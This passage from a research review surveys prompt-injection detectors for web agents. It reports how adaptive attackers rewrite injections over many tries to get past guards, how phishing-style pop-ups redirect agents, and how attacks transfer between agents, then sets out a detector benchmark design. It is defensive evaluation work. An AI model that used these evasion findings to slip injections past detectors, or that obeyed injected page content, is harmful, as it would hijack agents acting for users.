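Cao and colleagues tested WARD against an attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, that rewrote each attack up to 10 times using WARD's reasoning and a record of earlier tries. It got at least one attack past the smaller version of WARD for 5.6% of the examples and past the larger one for 3.1%. Before the last stage of training, which used the same attack program, the rates were 29% and 22%. They report that older guards let through far more attacks.

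These are good results, but the test had two limits. WARD had already trained against this attacker, although on other websites. The test also didn't include an agent, so an attack counted as a success if it passed the guard and a validator, also Gemini 3 Flash, judged it strong enough to redirect an agent.

To test WARD against a different attacker, Cao and colleagues used the adaptive attack from *PIArena*, in which GPT-5.1 rewrites many candidate attacks over up to five rounds. The 1,700 examples came from tasks such as answering questions and summarising, not from web pages. Attacks succeeded 92% of the time against PromptArmor and Prompt Guard, 46% against DataSentinel and 3% against WARD.

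The 3% is hard to interpret because the false-positive rates are missing. Attacks on DataSentinel succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four collections of mostly short texts, but only 0% to 11% on three collections of long ones, probably because it raises many false alarms on long documents. WARD was never trained on texts like these and might also flag many harmless ones.

### An outside test

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues got very different results for WARD. They placed pop-ups that resemble ordinary site notices, such as a request to sign in, on copies of pages from ten websites. Each pop-up has a button that leads to a page or download the attacker controls. An attack counts as successful only if the agent types into the attacker's login form, grants a permission or requests the file before the first alarm.

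The next table gives success rates for two kinds of agent, one given a screenshot and a list of page elements and one given only the screenshot. Unlike a page detector, DeAction checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task.

| Defence | Screenshot and elements, fixed attack | Revised attack | Screenshot only, fixed attack | Revised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
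| CLIP classifier from *WAInjectBench* | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Adaptation made a large difference to SnapGuard, but WARD already missed nearly all the fixed attacks. WARD had caught every attack in VPI-Bench, including the pop-ups, so it failed here because this kind of attack was unfamiliar. Like the misleading address field on the kettle shop's page, these notices could belong to a genuine site. Some developers would call them phishing and leave them to software that checks where a link leads.

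The revisions also made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent. The CLIP classifier flagged none of the fixed attacks, so they did not need revision to evade it, yet revision still raised their success rate by five or six percentage points. The similar increase with WARD may therefore have nothing to do with evasion.

The results also depend on counting only harm that comes before an alarm. With SnapGuard and the screenshot-only agent, the fixed attacks led the agent to the attacker's page in 77% of the runs that had such a page, but SnapGuard always raised an alarm before the agent did anything there. All the successful attacks were downloads, which needed only one click.

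Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. The fixed attacks no longer succeeded at all, but the guard's false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for the screenshot-only agent and to 77% for the other. On harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, they rose from zero to more than 40%. The retrained guard seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. It may also have memorised some of the attack pages, since the paper describes no separate set for testing its perfect detection. Nobody attacked the guard again after it was retrained.

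Cao and colleagues had expected a trade-off like this. When they discuss an attack that WARD missed, they warn that a stricter guard would probably also flag helpful content on ordinary pages.

### The number of tries

Chen and colleagues' adaptive attack, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts with an injection from their benchmark and revises it after each failure. Without a detector, the original injections succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on which of seven models ran the agent. With up to 64 tries, the adaptive attack succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. Changing the agent's answer was easier than making the agent change something in an application, with success rates of 41% and 8% against Sonnet 5.

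The researchers repeated the test on one of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first. The agent received a notice in place of any page the detector flagged.

| Tries allowed | Tasks with a successful attack, no detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

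The detector slows the attacker down, which may be enough if each try is expensive or risky. When the attacker gets 64 tries, it prevents a successful attack in about nine tasks out of 100. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages and reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

In this run, 848 of the 862 successful attacks used a page that had passed the detector. The user might not notice many of these attacks. When the attacker made the agent change something in an application, the agent also finished the user's own task in 182 of 194 cases.

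A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries, and companies count tries differently. For example, Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded, with up to 100 attempts in each environment. Each published rate covers 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% is about 30 to 45 successes. These could all have come from one environment, or there could have been at least one in every environment.

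VentureBeat reports cumulative attack success rates from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, measured on an agent that works through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 16 attempts would have been enough for a 95% success rate. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, so the rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the risk from many. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

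Real attackers may get much less feedback than these tests provide. Someone who hides an attack in a product review usually can't see which agents read it or what they did next. But an attacker can practise on another agent first. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pages that had worked against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on two others with the same defences. Average success rates were between 84% and 95%, compared with 97% to 98% for the same pages against the original agent. But most of those defences had stopped few attacks to begin with, so this is stronger evidence that attacks in general transfer between agents than that attacks which evade a good detector do.

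## How should a benchmark for web-agent detectors be designed?

A benchmark for web-agent detectors should give each detector what the agent itself receives, include many more harmless pages than current tests do, and report results for each kind of attack separately. It should also include an attacker who adapts to the detector and an agent that carries out whole tasks. No existing benchmark does all of this. Each requirement costs money or makes results harder to compare, and researchers disagree about several of them.

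### How low must the false-positive rate be?

Nearly all the pages an agent reads are harmless, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms. If π is the share of pages that contain an attack, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. In a million pages, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 harmless pages, so its precision is about 0.9%. With an FPR of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision is about 9%. Nobody knows the real share of attacked pages, so the table gives the precision for several possible shares, all at a TPR of 95%.

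| Share of pages attacked | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

A benchmark should therefore lead with TPR and FPR, and readers can put in whatever share of attacked pages they expect.

False alarms also add up over a task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and an agent reads 20 such pages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 2%.

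These figures assume that errors on different pages are independent, which is unlikely. Pages on one site share menus, forms and wording, so a detector that wrongly flags one page will often flag the next. The agent may also see almost the same page after each click. The errors therefore fall on fewer tasks than the formula predicts.

Liu's replay of the customer service tasks in τ-bench can be used to check the formula, which assumes that errors are independent. Protect AI's second model flagged 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs, and tasks had 2.27 outputs on average. The formula gives about 92% of tasks blocked, but the detector blocked 80%. For PIGuard, the formula gives 23%, and the detector blocked 21%. Part of the gap arises because tasks differ in length. A benchmark should count blocked tasks directly and use the formula only for rough planning.

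The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the agent does when the detector flags a page. Jacob and colleagues report detection rates at four false-alarm limits, from 1% down to 0.05%, and Liu reports them at 1%. If an agent stops at every flag, a 1% false-alarm rate per page would stop almost a fifth of 20-page tasks, so 0.1% is a better target. An agent that only asks its user for approval could tolerate more false alarms, although a user who gets many needless requests may start approving everything.

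### What should the detector judge?

A benchmark should mainly score detectors per observation, meaning everything the agent receives at one step, because the detector's decision stops or allows the action that follows. Scores for smaller pieces can make a detector look much better than it would be in use. In *WAInjectBench*, the combination of five text detectors flagged 2.48% of 806 harmless comments and issue reports, which were spread over 120 pages, or about 6.7 per page. Liu and colleagues estimate that at least one would be flagged on about 15.5% of pages, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.717.

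That estimate is close to the worst case. The combination flagged 20 segments, so at most 20 of the 120 pages, or 16.7%, were affected. If several of the flagged segments were on the same page, the true rate is lower. A benchmark that records which page each segment came from can count the flagged pages directly.

Segments still matter to a developer who wants to delete the injected passage and let the agent continue, so the benchmark should mark where each injection is. Wang and colleagues measure localisation with the Jaccard coefficient,

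J = |S ∩ S′| / |S ∪ S′|

where S is the set of injected segments and S′ is the set the detector flagged. They set J to 1 when both sets are empty, so a detector gets full marks for every clean page on which it flags nothing. A benchmark with many clean pages should average J over the attacked pages only. Marking the injection is easy when researchers inserted it themselves, but it takes a lot of work for attacks found on live sites.

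The rules also have to cover pages on which the detector gives no verdict. Chen and colleagues normally leave these out of the score. Jev 1.13, one of the models they tested, couldn't judge 11.65% of the HTML pages because they were too long, and it flagged 13.7% of the clean pages it did judge. If an agent blocked both the flagged pages and those the detector couldn't judge, it would block about 24% of clean pages, assuming clean and attacked pages were equally likely to be too long. If it let the unjudged pages through, the detector would give it no protection on them. Benchmark designers should choose one of these rules before testing and include every page in the score.

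Shire and Kim define the detector as a classifier that reads one string and stores nothing from earlier inputs. This makes tests simple and repeatable, but a detector can't recognise an action as unwanted without the user's request. Each test page should come with a user request, as in BrowseSafe++, and detectors that don't need the request can ignore it.

### Which harmless pages?

Matched controls show whether a detector responds to the injection or to something else on the page. The most direct score is the share of pairs in which the detector flags the attacked page and passes its control. A detector that flags the same pages with and without the injection scores zero, however high its TPR. One with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 20% on the controls scores between 75% and 80%, depending on how often it gets both pages of a pair wrong.

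The benchmark also needs ordinary pages, to show how often a detector would interrupt ordinary browsing. Controls don't show this, because they come from pages that somebody chose for an attack or, in BrowseSafe++, that already looked suspicious. Researchers can collect ordinary pages by having an agent carry out harmless tasks on many websites.

A few of these pages could contain a real injection, so reviewers need to check the pages that detectors flag, without knowing which detector flagged them. They can skip the rest, because a page that no detector flags can't count as a false alarm. Liu's clean replay avoids the problem of real injections, but it works only on simulated sites, and there are few of those.

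Jia and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms on broad language benchmarks, including multiple-choice exam questions. This takes little effort and covers many subjects. But these benchmarks are a poor substitute for web pages, because in Liu's tests a detector's false alarms on ordinary text didn't predict its false alarms on tool outputs.

A separate group should contain harmless pages full of instructions, such as checkout forms, cookie notices, help pages, security advice and issue reports that ask a colleague to do something. Some can include harmless banners, emails and posts, like those Cao and colleagues made for WARD, in the places where attacks would otherwise go.

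Generated examples aren't enough, however, because Shire and Kim's detectors learned not to flag them but still flagged harmless prompts from public collections. Most of these false alarms came from text structured like an injection, though the source of the text had a smaller, separate effect. At least half of the group should therefore come from real sites. The group's false-positive rate should be reported separately because it measures performance on hard cases, not in everyday use.

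### How many pages are enough?

If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 independent clean pages, we can say with 95% confidence that its true false-positive rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, zero false alarms on n pages give an upper bound of about 3/n. This bound comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of no false alarms when the true rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. WebSentinel raised one false alarm on 76 clean Mind2Web pages, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

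A test with 3,000 pages would be too strict for many good detectors, because passing it would require raising no false alarms. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing. With 20,000 pages, a detector can raise up to 12 false alarms and still show a rate below the limit, so one with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 79% of the time.

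Pages from the same site count for less than their number suggests. A standard correction is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of pages per site and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same site. If 3,000 pages come from 30 sites and ρ is 0.1 (an invented value), they are worth only about 275 independent pages, and zero false alarms would show only that the rate is below about 1.1%. A benchmark should therefore take a few pages from each of many sites. When it calculates intervals, it should resample whole sites, much as Liu resamples whole tasks.

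The same problem affects detection rates. PromptArmor caught 51 of the 84 WASP attacks, or 60.7%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.607 × 0.393 / 84) = 0.104

so the interval runs from 50% to 71%. Two detectors that scored 55% and 65% on these attacks could easily be equally good. Halving the margin takes four times as many attacks, and a margin of three percentage points takes about 1,000. Even a detector that caught all 84 could have a true miss rate of 3.5%, or more if several attacks are versions of the same one.

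### Which attacks, and in which views?

A benchmark should report separate results for attacks with and without explicit instructions, and include enough of each to measure detection reliably. BrowseSafe++ labels 37,095 of its injections as explicit in style, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. If its test set has the same proportions, it contains about 94 stealthy injections. A detector could miss all of them with little change in its overall score, and even a separate detection rate for them would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

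Separate results for each group also help when people disagree about definitions. A developer who considers a misleading form label fraud rather than prompt injection can ignore that group's results and still trust the rest of the benchmark.

A breakdown by the attacker's goal would be useful too. Liu distinguishes attacks that make the agent act, attacks that give it an unrelated task and attacks that change how it answers the user's question. Cao and colleagues use six types, including attacks on the agent's memory and attacks that only make it worse at its task. But each extra subgroup needs a few hundred attacks of its own, so a benchmark can't report every combination of goal, wording and position.

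A benchmark needs both real and constructed attacks. Chen and colleagues object to constructed attacks because these attacks may differ from real ones, so scores on them may not predict performance in use. But their own collection of real attacks has few live checkout pages and no attacks that change only pixels, and its selection favours injections that existing models recognise. Constructed attacks can fill these gaps, but a benchmark shouldn't average scores on the two kinds together. Real attacks are also hard to collect, because only a company with a widely used agent can gather tens of thousands of them, and it has to rewrite the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy.

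A benchmark should provide each page in every view the agents use. BrowseSafe++ keeps only injections that appear in every view, which makes comparisons between views fair but excludes attacks that exist in only one. Cao and colleagues instead label each injection as present in the HTML, the screenshot or both. With such labels, a benchmark can report one score for the attacks a detector could have seen and another for all the attacks that reach the agent. If a text detector misses a pop-up drawn only in the screenshot, the miss counts only in the second score, because the detector could not have seen the pop-up but the agent is still unprotected.

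At the prices in BrowseSafe++, running a frontier model on 20,000 pages costs roughly $380 to $3,600 for one view of each page, and three times as much for three views.

### Keeping training and test data apart

Cao and colleagues split their data by site. They use 709 real websites for ordinary training, 49 for training against an adaptive attacker, and 50 for testing, and they divide their imitation platforms in the same way. This prevents a detector from scoring well by remembering a site's layout.

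A benchmark should also hold out recent attacks and whole attack families, meaning all the versions of one attack. BrowseSafe++ has 26,791 distinct, dated injections from before July 2026 and 3,761 from the third quarter of that year. Training on the earlier injections and testing on the later ones would imitate real use. But only 19 combinations of technique, position and goal were new in the third quarter, so a split by date alone would mostly test familiar kinds of attack.

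Few injections will come from a new site, a new family and a new period all at once. Suppose a benchmark holds out a fifth of the sites, a fifth of the families and everything from the last quarter. If the three are independent, only about 0.5% of the injections, or 150, are new in every respect. It is therefore more practical to test each kind of novelty separately and use the 150 as a small additional test.

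These precautions don't help if a detector was trained on the test data before the benchmark divided it. Liu's audit is a simple first check. It searches training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of each clean text, and finds only exact copies, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. Many companies won't release their training data, but they could run such a search themselves and publish the number of matches. The results table should mark any detector whose training data nobody has checked.

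Developers should also fix the threshold before the test, as Jacob and colleagues recommend, using clean pages from other sites. Liu set the detection thresholds on the test data, at a 1% false-positive rate, and notes that this favours the detectors. With a threshold fixed beforehand, the false-positive rate in the test will differ somewhat from the target, as it did for BrowseSafe-Guard. That difference is useful to know because a developer who deploys the detector will face the same uncertainty.

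Setting a threshold for a very low rate takes a lot of data. With 10,000 calibration pages and a target of 0.1%, the threshold depends on about ten pages, so the actual rate could easily be a third higher or lower. Each version of a detector also needs its own threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times with different random seeds, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

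Shire and Kim froze their test pages and published checksums, which let anyone confirm that they are using the same data. A public test set is easy to inspect and repeat, but developers may train on it, deliberately or not. A sensible compromise is a frozen public part and a hidden part that the organisers replace every few months, though some hidden pages should stay for several rounds so that scores remain comparable. If a detector runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the hidden pages during the test. Organisers can't fully prevent this leak, so they should retire those pages sooner.

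### Attackers, whole tasks and speed

Any result against an adaptive attacker should be reported with the number of tries the attacker gets, the feedback it receives and the model that writes the attacks. A curve of results over the number of tries is more informative than a single figure, since BrowseSafe-Guard's protection shrank as the attacker got more tries.

Cao and colleagues report both the share of examples in which at least one try succeeded and the share of all tries that succeeded. If the attacker succeeds once in ten tries on every example, the first is 100% and the second is 10%. A benchmark should report the first as its main result, because one success is enough to harm the user.

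Shire and Kim leave adaptive attackers out of their benchmark, while Jia and colleagues consider them essential. Fixed attacks make comparisons between detectors cleaner, since every detector is tested on the same text. But they can't show how quickly a detector fails once an attacker adapts to it, so a benchmark needs both. The adaptive part will have to be smaller because each task takes repeated tries. The adaptive test of BrowseSafe-Guard averaged 17 tries on each of 1,024 tasks, or about 17,400 agent runs for one detector and one agent.

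Researchers also disagree about whether to test detectors on whole tasks. Shire and Kim object that end-to-end results also reflect the agent's own resistance to injections. That is a good reason to record the detector's verdict at every step, but not to leave out whole tasks. The benchmark should run the same tasks with and without the detector and log each verdict, when it arrived and what the agent did next.

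A benchmark should run its tasks many times to measure small effects. With WARD, the GPT-4o agent completed only two or three fewer of 802 harmless tasks, and an agent's results can vary that much by chance. The benchmark should also include long tasks. BrowseSafe-Guard had a false-positive rate of 6.9% and reduced task completion by 6.6 percentage points. These figures are so close that most of the tasks probably depended on a single page, so we can learn little from them about how the detector would affect a 20-page task.

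Vardanyan doubts that good detection is enough for agents with access to email or banking. Detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't eliminate any class of attack, and Vardanyan considers even very small failure rates unacceptable for such agents. A benchmark can't determine how much risk is acceptable, but it can report missed attacks in absolute numbers. If each user's agent reads 100 pages a day, one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and the detector misses 5% of attacks, each user would face a missed attack about once every five and a half years. A million users would together face about 180,000 a year, though not all of these would succeed.

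For a guard that runs in parallel with the agent, the delay at step t is

delay_t = max(0, g_t − a_t)

where g_t is the guard's time and a_t is the agent's. Average times can hide delays, because a guard that is faster on average may still be slower on long pages. The benchmark should report the median delay and the slowest 5%, along with the hardware and the length of the pages. Cost is easiest to understand per task. At the prices in BrowseSafe++, checking 20 pages costs about 0.4 cents with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $0.38 and $3.61 with the frontier models.

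### A worked specification

The sizes below are one reasonable choice for a benchmark that tests whether a detector stays under a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Part | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages | 20,000 from at least 2,000 sites | FPR per page, with an interval based on sites |
| Harmless pages full of instructions | 3,000, at least half from real sites | FPR for each type of page |
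| Attacked pages with matched controls | 1,000 pairs in each of four groups: real explicit, constructed explicit, text without an explicit instruction, and pixel changes | TPR for each group and share of pairs judged correctly |
| Calibration pages | 10,000 from other sites | Threshold, fixed before the test |
| Hidden part | Half of the test pages, partly replaced every quarter | Difference from the public score |
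| Adaptive attacks | 300 attacker goals, up to 64 tries each | Success after 1, 8, 16 and 64 tries |
| Whole tasks | 1,000 harmless tasks of about 20 pages, run repeatedly with and without the detector | Tasks interrupted, tasks completed, delay and cost |

The margin of error is at most about three percentage points for each group of 1,000 pairs and about six for the 300 attacker goals. The organisers should count versions of the same attack as one when they check these numbers.

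Suppose a detector flags eight of the 20,000 ordinary pages, 950 of 1,000 attacked pages with real explicit instructions, and 100 of 1,000 attacked pages with misleading text but no instruction. Its FPR is 0.04%, and if errors are independent, the upper confidence limit is about 0.07%, so it passes. It would falsely interrupt about 0.8% of ordinary 20-page tasks. If one page in 10,000 contained an explicit attack, about 19% of its flags would be correct. A developer could reasonably let this detector stop the agent when it detects an explicit command, but would need other protection against misleading form fields.

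The last table compares four existing tests on web pages with these requirements.

| Requirement | WAInjectBench | WebSentinel | WARD | BrowseSafe++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on whole pages | Screenshots only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matched controls | No | For some attacks | In its own test set | Yes |
| Ordinary pages | 361, as screenshots | A few hundred | About 7,600 steps on mock sites | No |
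| Harmless pages full of instructions | Number not given | Some pop-ups and comments | Yes | Some, among the controls |
| Views | Text segments, screenshots | HTML, screenshots | Page text, screenshots | Four |
| Separate results for attacks without explicit instructions | Yes | No | No | Labels only |
| Attacks from live websites | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training and test data kept apart | By attack, in one experiment | No training | By site | Random or unstated |
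| Training-data audit | No | No | Partly | No |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Mostly defaults | Yes-or-no verdicts | Yes-or-no verdicts | Yes |
| Hidden or refreshed part | No | No | No | No |
| Adaptive attacker, maximum tries | No fixed budget | 20 | 10 | 64 |
| Runs with an agent | No | Single steps | Whole tasks | Whole tasks |
| Speed and cost | No | Relative only | Speed | Both |

BrowseSafe++ would be the easiest of the four to extend. Its live-site injections have dates, so splitting them by date needs no new data, and Perplexity could collect ordinary pages from those its browser agent reads every day. Adding misleading form labels and pixel changes would take more work, because researchers would have to construct most of those attacks.
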